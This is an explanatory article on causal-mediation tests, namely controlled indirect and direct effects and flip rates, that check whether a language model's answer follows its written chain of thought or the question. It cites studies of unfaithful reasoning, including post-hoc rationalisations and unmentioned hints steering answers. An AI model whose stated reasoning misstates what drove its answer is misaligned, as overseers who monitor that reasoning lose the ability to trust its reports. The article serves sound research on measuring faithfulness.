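# Controlled indirect and direct effects as tests of whether a language model's answer follows its reasoning or the question

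## The question, the written reasoning and the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues described it in 2022, and researchers have since used it widely on mathematics and logic problems. The steps often make the answer more accurate, though not on every task. They also read like an explanation of how the model got from the question to the answer. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, interest in using the steps to interpret and monitor models is growing, but nothing guarantees that the steps match the process behind the model's decision.

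A reader of a model's reasoning wants to know whether that reasoning produced the answer, and occasionally the text makes plain that it did not. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of science questions. The researchers asked a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned with an earlier method for improving reasoning, what students could most likely determine just by observing two fossils from different rock layers. Its reasoning concluded that students could find the relative age of the fossils, "not the exact age", but the model then chose the option "the exact age of the fossils".

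Most cases are harder to interpret, because the model picks the option its reasoning points to. Two explanations fit equally well: the model may have worked the answer out from the steps, or the question alone may have settled the answer and the steps may be a post-hoc rationalisation, text that justifies a choice already made.

The controlled indirect effect (CIE) and the controlled direct effect (CDE) are used to test whether a language model's answer follows its written reasoning or the question. To measure the CIE, an experimenter keeps the question, replaces the reasoning with a version that leads to a different answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes. To measure the CDE, the experimenter keeps the reasoning, replaces the question, and again checks whether the answer changes.

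Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, took the names of the indirect and direct effects from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect, and applied them to written reasoning. The idea of treating the question, reasoning and answer as three causal variables comes from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues (July 2026) use the simplest version of the two measurements, the flip rate, which is the share of test items whose answer changes after the swap.

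### Why a shortcut is possible

Z is the question, X is the reasoning and Y is the answer, with lowercase letters for particular instances. In an example from Bao and colleagues, z is a request for the sum of 625126 and 542611, x is the digit-by-digit addition starting from the ones place, and y is 1167737. Their Z also includes the task description and any worked examples, and in their experiments they vary this surrounding text while keeping the underlying problem the same. The CDE involves a bigger change, replacing the question with one that has a different right answer.

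A language model of the usual kind is autoregressive: it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The probability that it writes reasoning x and then answer y, given question z, therefore splits into two factors:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z, x)

The factor p(x | z) covers the reasoning, and p(y | z, x) covers the answer, which is still conditioned on the question z. The shortcut is possible because the question remains in the context when the model produces its answer, so attention lets the answer tokens draw on the question tokens directly as well as on the reasoning. Ordinary training gives the model no particular reason to rely on one over the other. For example, Bao and colleagues found that on six-digit additions, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote faulty steps and then the right sum about 65% of the time, which makes it unlikely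 that the sum came from the steps.

In the ideal case the question drops out of the answer step:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

The answer Y is conditionally independent of the question Z given the written reasoning X, written Y ⊥ Z | X, if changing the question while keeping the same reasoning leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged. The question then influences the answer only by shaping the reasoning, along the chain Z → X → Y. The model is like an examiner who receives a worksheet with the question torn off and has to write down whatever answer the worksheet leads to.

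The equation is not sufficient by itself. A model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies it, because neither the question nor the reasoning matters to that model. Two separate things need checking: whether the reasoning affects the answer, and whether the question affects the answer other than through the reasoning. Bao and colleagues get four possible structures out of this:

- **Causal chain:** only the reasoning acts on the answer. This is the ideal.
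- **Common cause:** the question gives rise to both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer.
- **Full connection:** both the question and the reasoning act on the answer. An autoregressive model has this structure by default, though on a given task it can behave like any of the others.
- **Isolation:** neither acts on the answer.

The controlled indirect effect (CIE) tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer, and the controlled direct effect (CDE) tests whether the question affects the answer other than through the reasoning.

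Wang and colleagues give a practical reason for not training a model to make its answers depend on the reasoning alone. A question has many valid lines of reasoning, and a model trained this way from the start may learn to write poor reasoning that merely states the answer. The question also helps the model interpret what it has written. Models are therefore usually allowed to use the question directly when answering, which lets them bypass the reasoning.

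### Changing one thing at a time

Reading more transcripts does not settle the matter, even with the equation above. Written reasoning usually repeats enough of the question to identify it, so in ordinary transcripts z can be worked out from x. The conditional independence then holds trivially, even for a model that takes every answer straight from the question. The equation is informative only as a claim about what the model *would* answer for pairs of question and reasoning that do not normally occur together.

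*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small models on synthetic problems, defines a weak and a strong form of faithfulness. A chain is faithful in the weak, observational sense if each step is consistent with the one before, but it could still be an after-the-fact explanation of the answer. The strong form requires the answer to follow from the reasoning for every pairing of question and reasoning, including mismatched pairs.

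Producing such pairs requires an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting the system produce it. This is easy with a language model because the experimenter can replace the model's reasoning with other text and let the model continue to the answer.

A counterfactual is what something would be if some fact were different. Counterfactual reasoning, x′, leads to a different answer from the original reasoning, and a counterfactual question, z′, has a different right answer from the original question. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator. Here the candidate mediator is the reasoning, and the aim is to find out how much of the question's effect on the answer passes through it.

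Paul and colleagues illustrate the swaps with an item from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. (Their formulas use X for the question and R for the reasoning.) The original question z is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. In GPT-4's reasoning x, Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea, earthquakes and horses, and Vulcan is the Roman god of fire and the forge, so they represent different things and belong to different mythologies, which supports "no". GPT-4 also wrote the altered question z′, which replaces Vulcan with Neptune. In the reasoning for that question, x′, Neptune is also a god of the sea and has a similar role to Poseidon, which supports "yes".

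Two questions and two pieces of reasoning make four combinations. For each combination, the table gives the expected answer from a hypothetical model that follows only the reasoning and from one that follows only the question.

| Combination | Question about | Reasoning about | Goes only by the reasoning | Goes only by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z, x) | Vulcan | Vulcan | no | no |
| (z, x′) | Vulcan | Neptune | yes | no |
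| (z′, x) | Neptune | Vulcan | no | yes |
| (z′, x′) | Neptune | Neptune | yes | yes |

The imaginary models give the same answers as one another for (z, x) and (z′, x′), the only pairs that occur when a model writes its own reasoning. Their answers differ only for the mixed pairs, (z, x′) and (z′, x).

The CIE compares (z, x) with (z, x′), and the CDE compares (z, x) with (z′, x). A model that follows only the reasoning changes its answer in the CIE comparison and keeps it in the CDE comparison, while a model that follows only the question does the reverse. Neither measurement uses (z′, x′), the normal run on the Neptune question. Real models fall between these extremes and vary from item to item, so a single item is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues compute both rates over 500 test questions per dataset and count a high CIE and a low CDE as signs of faithfulness.

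The Poseidon example has a weakness. In the combination (z, x′), the reasoning is about Neptune but the question is about Vulcan. If the model still answers "no", it may have disregarded the reasoning, but "no" is also a sensible answer when the reasoning has nothing to do with Vulcan. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem when they change the reasoning. They prompt a second model to write counterfactual reasoning about the *same* question, together with a different answer that follows from it. For the Vulcan question, the second model would have to argue that Poseidon and Vulcan are alike, say because both are major gods with power over natural forces. The symbol x′ is best kept for such reasoning.

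There is no equally simple repair for (z′, x), where the reasoning was correct for a question that is no longer there. It is also unreasonable to require strict independence from the question on some tasks. The Vulcan reasoning concludes that the gods differ, which supports "no" only because the question was whether they are similar. If the question had been whether they are different, the same text would support "yes". Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they blocked the answer step's access to the question. On true-or-false items, a full block could hide the statement the model had to judge, so they blocked only 80% of the question's tokens, and on multiple-choice items they left the answer options visible. Part of the question is needed to turn a conclusion into an answer, and a model can legitimately use that part.

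### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness here means the degree to which the answer comes from the written reasoning. Paul and colleagues define it differently, as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a *correct* answer. It is better to leave correctness out of the definition because it conflicts with the test. A model that follows its reasoning has to answer "yes" to the Vulcan question when the reasoning argues for "yes", even though "yes" is wrong.

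Faithfulness is also commonly used in a broader sense. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines it as whether the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual computational process. This standard is much more demanding, and a model can meet the narrow one while failing it. Suppose the question contains a hint at a wrong option, the hint leads the model to write reasoning that favours that option without mentioning the hint, and the answer follows from that reasoning. The chain Z → X → Y is intact, but the reader never learns that the hint led to the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen in practice. Suggesting an incorrect answer or reordering the options changed models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention these influences.

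As the model writes its reasoning, the hidden states it computes at each token also depend on the question. Information about the question can therefore reach the answer through the reasoning positions without appearing in the words. Wang and colleagues count such information as having passed through the reasoning, and swap the visible text to check whether the words themselves support the answer. This seems reasonable, but "through the reasoning" can then mean through the hidden states or through the words, and someone reading the transcript can see only the words. Paul and colleagues accept a similar limit, in that their analysis does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning process.

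Other researchers study the internal process directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the hidden states and the visible text, and tracks both as the reasoning proceeds. The two follow more similar trends in faithful cases, particularly near the end of the reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports interventions on internal features that matter to both the written reasoning and the model's prediction. These shared features had similar effects whether the model reasoned first or answered directly, which suggests that a model can use the same internal knowledge either way. If so, when an answer stays the same after the reasoning is changed, the model may have had the relevant knowledge all along, with the written reasoning as one of several ways to access it. The answer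 need not have come from a separate, hidden line of thought.

Many models that reason at length produce long, exploratory thinking first, then a tidier explanation, then the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) keeps Z, X and Y for these models and adds a fourth variable, T, for the thinking. The thinking, like the question, can affect the answer without going through the explanation. An experimenter who replaces only the explanation therefore leaves this direct effect in place.

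## Direct and indirect effects, natural and controlled

Epidemiologists separated direct from indirect effects decades before anyone applied the terms to language models. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when researchers can distinguish an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, expressed the effects as formulas that also cover nonlinear systems, and Paul and colleagues cite his paper as the basis for their analysis of written reasoning. Pearl defines a controlled direct effect but no controlled indirect effect, and he explains why.

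### The four classical effects

Y(z, x) is the result when an experimenter sets the question to z and the reasoning to x. X(z) is the reasoning that the model writes on its own for question z. Subtraction needs numbers, so let Y equal 1 when the model gives its original answer and 0 otherwise. The average E[Y] is then the probability of the original answer. (Pearl's letters are the other way round, with X for the cause and Z for the intermediate variable.)

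Suppose the question changes from z to z′. The total effect (TE) compares two ordinary runs:

TE = E[Y(z′, X(z′))] − E[Y(z, X(z))]

The model gets the new question, writes whatever reasoning it writes for it, and answers. Every influence of the question counts, by whatever route.

For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter picks one piece of reasoning, x, and supplies it in both runs:

CDE(x) = E[Y(z′, x)] − E[Y(z, x)]

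Only the question differs, so any change in the result comes directly from the question. The controlled direct effect can depend on the choice of x.

The natural direct effect (NDE) leaves the experimenter no choice of reasoning. It keeps the reasoning that the model wrote for the original question:

NDE = E[Y(z′, X(z))] − E[Y(z, X(z))]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the original question and gives the model the reasoning it would have written for the other one:

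NIE = E[Y(z, X(z′))] − E[Y(z, X(z))]

Pearl explains the difference between "natural" and "controlled" direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin stays at zero, its natural level without the drug, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that aspirin dose is not zero.

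The natural direct effect also resembles a legal standard that Pearl takes from a court ruling on discrimination. The standard is whether the employer would have treated the employee the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The equivalent for a language model is whether it would have given the same answer to a different question with the same reasoning.

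A model that samples its text can write many different pieces of reasoning for one question, and the natural effects then become averages. Pearl derives these forms for systems in which nothing unmeasured influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome:

NDE = Σₓ {E[Y | z′, x] − E[Y | z, x]} · P(x | z)

NIE = Σₓ E[Y | z, x] · {P(x | z′) − P(x | z)}

The first formula is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model writes each piece of reasoning for the original question. The second keeps the original question fixed and changes only how often each piece of reasoning occurs. Ordinary sampling from a language model satisfies Pearl's condition, because the text so far determines the next token's probabilities and the random draws are independent of each other.

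In medicine, natural effects are much harder to measure than controlled ones. A researcher would need to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, and could find out only by treating that patient. Robins and Greenland showed that a trial that randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if it is a crossover trial, in which each person goes through both conditions.

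Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, describe a stronger design that can do it. The researcher first randomises the treatment and records the mediator and the outcome. The same people then receive the opposite treatment while the researcher holds the mediator at its recorded value. This requires that nothing carries over from the first round to the second, which is hard to ensure with patients but easy with a language model. The experimenter saves the reasoning, starts a fresh context, and pastes the saved text after the new question.

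### An example with interaction

Suppose a model has the following probabilities of giving its original answer. Here x′ is the reasoning that the model would write for z′, as natural effects require, like the Neptune text in the Poseidon example. Usually, x′ means reasoning about the *same* question that leads to a different answer.

| | Reasoning x | Reasoning x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Question z | 0.9 | 0.2 |
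| Question z′ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Changing only the question takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, a direct drop of 0.2. Changing only the reasoning takes it from 0.9 to 0.2, an indirect drop of 0.7. These add up to 0.9. But when both change, as they do in an ordinary run on the new question, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.1, and the total drop is 0.8. (Pearl subtracts the starting value from the new one, so in his formulas these effects are −0.2, −0.7 and −0.8.)

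The discrepancy of 0.1 comes from interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. Changing the question lowers the probability of the original answer by 0.2 when the model has reasoning x, but by only 0.1 when it has x′. Changing the reasoning lowers it by 0.7 under question z and by 0.6 under z′. A plausible explanation is that when the reasoning points away from the original answer, that answer's probability is already low, so changing the question can't lower it much further.

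A regression equation of the kind Chetty and Imai use makes the interaction explicit. Let T be 1 for the new question and 0 for the old one, and let M be 1 for the new reasoning and 0 for the old. The four probabilities then fit

E[Y] = 0.9 − 0.2T − 0.7M + 0.1TM

The controlled direct effect is −0.2 + 0.1M, so its size depends on which reasoning the experimenter holds fixed. Without the 0.1M term, it would be −0.2 for either reasoning and would equal the natural direct effect. The direct and indirect effects would then add up to the total effect.

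Pearl's decomposition adds up even with interaction, because it measures one of the two effects in the reverse direction:

TE(z → z′) = NIE(z → z′) − NDE(z′ → z)

The probability at (z, x) is 0.9. Replacing the reasoning lowers it by 0.7, to 0.2. Replacing the question as well lowers it by another 0.1, to 0.1, for a total drop of 0.8. This second change is the natural direct effect of going from z′ back to z, with its sign reversed. Going back to z while keeping x′ would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, so the formula gives −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8.

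The experimenter can also change the question first, which produces a drop of 0.2, and then the reasoning, which produces a further drop of 0.6. Vansteelandt, in *Mediation analysis*, credits Robins and Greenland with this version. They define the "total indirect effect" as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So the indirect drop is 0.7 or 0.6, depending on which question is in place when the reasoning changes. Chetty and Imai also give a formula that averages over the two orders, which gives an indirect drop of 0.65 and a direct drop of 0.15.

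No single order is correct, but the choice matters for the two measurements on language models. Both start from (z, x) and change one thing, so they produce the 0.7 and the 0.2, which need not add up to the total effect. A CIE of 70% and a CDE of 20% are therefore not shares of a whole with 10% unexplained.

Interaction can also hide an effect completely. For Pearl's aspirin patient, the drug as normally taken leads to recovery, so the total effect is as large as it can be. Yet the natural direct effect is zero, and so is the natural indirect effect if aspirin does nothing by itself. A language model could behave the same way if it kept its original answer whenever the question and the reasoning disagreed. Swapping only the question or only the reasoning would then leave its answer unchanged, although the answer would change whenever both changed together.

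### Why there is no classical controlled indirect effect

Holding the reasoning fixed while changing the question isolates the direct path, because the question can no longer affect the answer through the reasoning. The indirect path can't be isolated in the same way, because the direct path has no intermediate variable that the experimenter could hold constant to block it. Holding the question itself constant would block the direct path, but then there would be no change in the question whose effect could be measured.

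Pearl concludes that the controlled form "has no parallel in indirect effects". His natural indirect effect gets around the problem by leaving the question alone and supplying, from outside, the reasoning that the other question *would have* produced. The replacement therefore has to be X(z′). If the experimenter substitutes some other text that argues for a different answer, the comparison becomes

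E[Y(z, x′)] − E[Y(z, x)]

This is a valid causal quantity, but it measures the effect of the reasoning on the answer, which is only the second link of the chain Z → X → Y. It does not show whether the question affects the reasoning. If a model writes the same reasoning for every question, the question has no indirect effect on its answers, yet replacing the reasoning might change all of them. Under Pearl's definitions, the comparison is a controlled *direct* effect, with the reasoning as the cause and the question held fixed.

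The name is therefore misleading, but this matters little for the measurement. Different questions nearly always lead a model to write different reasoning, so the first link is rarely in doubt. The swap tests the uncertain part, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

Later surveys of mediation analysis also leave out a controlled indirect effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) lists controlled direct effects, natural direct and indirect effects, and interventional direct and indirect effects. Interventional effects draw the mediator at random from the values it tends to take under a given exposure, instead of using the value a particular person would have had. Chetty and Imai cover the same types and note that the controlled direct effect has no decomposition like the one for natural effects.

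According to Chetty and Imai, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the natural indirect effect if the exposure and the mediator do not interact. If they do interact, the result can depend on where the experimenter holds the reasoning. In the worked example, which has interaction, the subtraction gives a drop of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with the reasoning held at x, and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 with it held at x′.

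With interaction, the subtraction can even give a nonzero indirect effect when the true one is zero. Suppose the model in the example wrote reasoning x for both questions. The total drop would then be 0.2, all of it direct. Subtracting the controlled direct drop at x′, which would still be 0.1, would leave 0.1 that looks like an effect through the reasoning.

The subtraction instead gives a quantity that Robins and Greenland considered, the amount of disease caused by an exposure that doctors could prevent by controlling the intermediate variable. They showed that researchers can estimate this amount as a fraction of the disease the exposure causes, even when the exposure and the intermediate interact. In the original example, fixing the reasoning at x reduces the drop from 0.8 to 0.2, so it prevents 75% of the question's effect. This percentage can differ from the share of the effect that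 passes through the reasoning.

Pearl mentions that one can also remove a direct path by cutting it, instead of holding a variable constant. For example, if the law forbids employers to ask applicants about their gender, and nothing else reveals it, gender can influence hiring only through qualifications. Cutting the path is usually a thought experiment or a policy proposal, but an experimenter can do it in a language model, as Wang and colleagues did when they blocked the answer step's access to most of the question.

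### Who writes the reasoning

Paul and colleagues give the words "natural" and "controlled" different meanings. They call an effect natural if the tested model wrote the reasoning and controlled if GPT-4 wrote it. They planned to measure natural effects for models with more than 100 billion parameters, which they considered able to write plausible reasoning, and controlled effects for models with fewer than 20 billion. Their results do not follow this division strictly, since they report both natural and controlled effects for ChatGPT, for example.

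Pearl distinguishes natural from controlled effects by how the experimenter chooses the value of the mediator, while Paul and colleagues distinguish them by who wrote the reasoning text. If the tested model writes its own reasoning for both z and z′, Paul and colleagues' natural effects have the same design as Pearl's. If GPT-4 writes the reasoning, the direct effect is also a controlled direct effect in Pearl's sense, because the text comes from outside the tested model and stays the same while the question changes. Only the controlled indirect effect has no counterpart in Pearl's framework.

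The indirect effect can depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's, while LLaMA-2-70B's was 12.1 with its own reasoning and 24.1 with GPT-4's.

Paul and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the replacement reasoning is. They define it as the reasoning for the altered question, as in the Neptune example, which is close to what Pearl's natural indirect effect requires. But in the prompt they cite for producing it, which they also used for training data, they give GPT-4 a question with its correct answer and ask for "counterfactual" intermediate steps, without mentioning an altered question. The items they print to illustrate the mediation analysis also contain replacement reasoning about the original question.

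In one of these items, the question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In the replacement reasoning, the party was registered in the USA, where people living in England can vote. Given this text, GPT-4 still answered "false", while LLaMA-3-70B switched to "true". Paul and colleagues marked GPT-4's answer as a failure and LLaMA's as a success, so the marks show whether a model followed the reasoning.

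The other question is whether an albatross of the wandering species could cover the distance between Bucharest and New York in one non-stop flight. GPT-4 switched its answer and LLaMA-3-70B did not. But the replacement text says only that the bird could not manage the flight *if* the distance were more than 15,000 km. It does not claim that the distance is that long, so LLaMA-3-70B's answer of "true" is consistent with the text, and marking it as unfaithful seems too harsh.

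Replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning for an altered question measures an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, at least when the tested model writes the replacement. But like the Neptune text, the replacement may be irrelevant to the original question. False reasoning about the original question is relevant, but the model might never have written it for any question. Using it as the replacement tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but doesn't measure how much of the question's influence passes through the reasoning.

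Wang and colleagues credit both of their measurements to Paul and colleagues but compute something different. Their baseline is the answer the tested model gives after its own reasoning. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the counterfactual reasoning for the CIE and the counterfactual question for the CDE.

Averaging this CDE over the test items gives what Pearl calls the *natural* direct effect, because each item keeps the reasoning the model produced by itself. In Paul and colleagues' terms, the CIE mixes the two types, using natural reasoning before the swap and controlled reasoning after it. The swap therefore changes the writer as well as the argument, whereas in Paul and colleagues' controlled version GPT-4 writes both texts.

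### Accuracy lost and answers changed

The scores differ as well. Paul and colleagues measure how much accuracy falls:

Indirect effect = accuracy at (z, x) − accuracy at (z, x′)

Direct effect = accuracy at (z, x) − accuracy at (z′, x)

A positive score means a drop, which is the opposite of Pearl's sign convention. For the direct effect, the formula doesn't specify which answer counts as correct once the question has changed. Paul and colleagues interpret a high direct effect as a sign that the model relies on the question. This makes sense only if the original question's answer still counts as correct, because a model that followed the new question would then lose accuracy.

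Wang and colleagues use the flip rate, in which it does not matter whether either answer is correct.

The scores can be far apart. For example, in an invented set of 100 multiple-choice items, the model first gets 70 right, and then the experimenter replaces its reasoning.

| Before the swap | After the swap | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
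| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 5 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 15 |

After the swap the model has 20 + 10 = 30 items right, so accuracy falls by 40 points. The number of changed answers is 50 + 10 + 5 = 65, so the flip rate is 65%. In general, for N items,

accuracy drop = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / N

flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right + wrong to another wrong) / N

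The flip rate counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy drop is the share of answers that change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right. The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the size of the accuracy drop.

The accuracy version is negative when more answers go from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Paul and colleagues report a CIE of −2.3 points for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on a causal understanding task with 175 test items, a net change of about four answers. They note that the smaller models were close to guessing on this task, and a model that guesses can easily gain a few correct answers by luck.

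A perfectly faithful model can also get a negative score. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no items right, and the replacement reasoning always argues for the opposite of its first answer. If the model followed the reasoning every time, its 40 right answers would become wrong and its 60 wrong answers would become right. The flip rate would be 100%, but accuracy would rise from 40% to 60%, for an indirect effect of −20 points.

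If the replacement reasoning always argues for a wrong answer, a model that follows it completely gets every item wrong, so its accuracy drops by its full initial value. A model that starts at 55% accuracy can lose at most 55 points, while one that starts at 95% can lose 95. The accuracy drop therefore mixes ability with faithfulness, which makes it a poor measure for comparing strong and weak models, and the flip rate is better for this.

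A weakness of the flip rate is that it counts random changes, which at least partly cancel out in an accuracy score. Suppose the worked example was a yes-or-no item and the model sampled its answer from the given probabilities. Two runs at (z, x) would differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The expected flip rate would be 34% for the question swap and 74% for the reasoning swap, compared with drops in probability of 0.2 and 0.7. Randomness therefore inflates the smaller effect much more in relative terms. Wang and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.7, at which repeated runs can give different answers, so some of their flips may be chance.

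Neither score measures whether the new answer is the one the new reasoning supports. On a multiple-choice item, a model can switch from its first answer to an option that neither text supports.

The table sets out the usages side by side. For Pearl's effects, "reasoning" stands in for any mediator.

| Term | What changes | Where the reasoning comes from | Score | Classical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
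| Controlled direct effect, Pearl | Question | The experimenter picks one text for both runs | Difference in average outcome | – |
| Natural direct effect, Pearl | Question | What the model writes for z, in both runs | Difference in average outcome | – |
| Natural indirect effect, Pearl | Reasoning | What the model writes for z, then what it would write for z′ | Difference in average outcome | – |
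| Natural direct and indirect effects, Paul and colleagues | Question or reasoning | The tested model | Accuracy lost | Natural effects, if the replacement is the reasoning for z′ |
| Controlled direct effect, Paul and colleagues | Question | GPT-4 | Accuracy lost | Controlled direct effect |
| Controlled indirect effect, Paul and colleagues | Reasoning | GPT-4, before and after | Accuracy lost | Controlled direct effect of the reasoning on the answer |
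| Controlled direct effect, Wang and colleagues | Question | The tested model | Share of answers changed | Natural direct effect |
| Controlled indirect effect, Wang and colleagues | Reasoning | The tested model, then DeepSeek-V3.2 | Share of answers changed | Controlled direct effect of the reasoning on the answer |

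## Changing the reasoning and keeping the question

Wang and colleagues measure the CIE in four steps, which they repeat for 500 test questions per dataset:

1. The tested model gets a question z, writes its reasoning x and gives an answer a.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 gets the same question and an answer to it, after three worked examples. It writes counterfactual reasoning x′ and the answer t that this reasoning leads to. The prompt requires t to differ from the answer supplied.
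3. The experimenter puts x′ where x was, after the unchanged question, and the tested model gives a new answer b.
4. The item scores 1 if b differs from a, and 0 if they are the same.

The CIE is the average score:

CIE = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[bᵢ ≠ aᵢ]

M is the number of items, and 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 500 items, each changed answer adds 0.002 to the CIE, so a CIE of 0.962 means 481 changed answers.

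One science question in Wang and colleagues' paper asks which change in the Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle: (A) deposition of sediments, (B) uplifting of a mountain, (C) formation of ocean trenches or (D) movement of tectonic plates. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B linked the water cycle to weathering and erosion, linked those to the movement of tectonic plates, and answered D, but the correct answer is A.

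Suppose DeepSeek then wrote that rain and meltwater carry rock off a mountain, that the land rises as its load gets lighter, and that uplift is therefore the change most closely tied to the water cycle. This invented x′ supports B. Llama's new answer could be any of the four:

| New answer | Changed? | Follows x′? |
|---|---|---|
| A, sediments | yes | no |
| B, mountain | yes | yes |
| C, trenches | yes | no |
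| D, plates | no | no |

### From a changed answer to a followed argument

A high CIE supports the claim that a model's answers follow its reasoning only if several things are true:

- The answers changed because of the swap, not by chance.
- The model moved to the answer that the new reasoning supports.
- The model used the argument, not just a closing sentence that names an option.
- The model relies on its own reasoning as it relies on the replacement.

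Random sampling accounts for some changes. A model that picked at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, whatever the reasoning.

Moving to the supported answer is also a stricter requirement than changing. In the example, Llama might read the weak argument for mountains, reconsider, and choose sediments. The CIE counts this as a point for faithfulness, although the answer contradicts the text in front of the model. The following rate counts only answers that match the one the new reasoning supports:

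Following rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[bᵢ = tᵢ]

DeepSeek already supplies t with every piece of counterfactual reasoning, so this score would need no further runs. The CIE formula leaves t out.

On a yes-or-no question, the following rate and the CIE are the same if x′ argues against the model's own first answer and the model gives a valid answer, because there is only one other answer to move to. On multiple-choice questions they can differ, but how much they plausibly differ depends on the dataset. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the untuned Llama was right on 461 of 500 items and changed 481 answers after the swap. If both figures come from the same run, at least 442 of the changes went from a right answer to a wrong one. The arguments it had just been given seem to be the only plausible reason for the model to give up so many right answers on easy questions, so its following rate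 is probably close to its CIE. The same inference doesn't work for LogiQA, a set of logic questions that the model gets right 45% of the time.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) scores faithfulness on tasks in which the model writes an intermediate structure that a fixed procedure can turn into a decision. An item counts as strongly faithful if the model's decision matches what its structure implies and, after the experimenter alters the structure, the new decision matches what the altered structure implies. Free-text reasoning has no such procedure, so the experimenter has to trust the rewriter's t or ask another model what the text implies.

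A model can also switch to the answer the reasoning supports without using the argument. Counterfactual reasoning for a multiple-choice item often ends by naming an option, and a model that copies this option gets a perfect score. Paul and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned on reasoning for multiple-choice questions learned to copy the answer, which the reasoning often contained. A copied answer depends on the written text, but only on its last line. An experimenter could check for copying by deleting the sentence that names the option, or by keeping that sentence and scrambling the steps before it.

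### Which answer the new reasoning contradicts

The prompt for DeepSeek has a slot for a "given answer". Wang and colleagues do not specify whether this is the correct answer or the tested model's own answer, and the choice can change the score a lot.

In the water-cycle example, the model answered D and the correct answer was A. If the slot contains D, x′ has to support A, B or C, so a model that follows it must change its answer. If the slot contains A, x′ may support D. A model that follows it then stays at D, and the CIE counts the model as having ignored the reasoning.

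On a yes-or-no task, reasoning against the correct answer always argues for the wrong one. A model that follows it every time changes all its right answers and keeps all its wrong ones, so its CIE equals its accuracy. With k options, and x′ arguing for each wrong option equally often, a perfect follower scores

CIE = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × (k − 2)/(k − 1)

The published scores are too high for the changed reasoning, x′, to have contradicted the correct answer. After training with FRODO, a method from Paul and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 71.8% on StrategyQA and a controlled indirect effect (CIE) of 0.994. Over 500 questions, that is 141 wrong answers and 497 changed answers, so at least 138 of the wrong answers changed. The questions are yes-or-no, so if x′ contradicted the correct answer, it supported the model's original answer in all 138 cases, and the model changed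 its answer anyway. A model trained to follow its reasoning is very unlikely to do this. If x′ instead contradicted the model's own answer, a model that almost always follows its reasoning would produce 497 changes.

An untuned model gives a similar result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, gets 26.0% of LogiQA's four-option questions right. At this accuracy, the formula gives a CIE of 0.753 for a perfect follower, but the model's CIE is 0.980.

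On balance, the scores suggest that x′ contradicts the model's own answer rather than the correct one, though the paper does not confirm this. One piece of evidence against this is that Wang and colleagues supply the correct answer when they use the same prompt to produce training data. Another is that the untuned Llama's CIE on StrategyQA (0.612) nearly equals its accuracy (60.8%), as we would expect if x′ contradicted the correct answer and the model always followed its reasoning. But that match is probably a coincidence, because the R1 model has the same accuracy on StrategyQA and a CIE of 0.734.

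The model's own answer is also the better choice for a flip rate, because following the reasoning then always produces a flip. But each tested model needs its own set of counterfactuals, so two models' scores come from different texts. And when a model's first answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, x′ has to support the right one. The model may then change its answer because x′ cued a fact it had already learned, or because it would have answered correctly on a second attempt anyway. Reporting flip rates separately for items the model first got right and items it first got wrong would show how much this matters.

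### When the model corrects the reasoning

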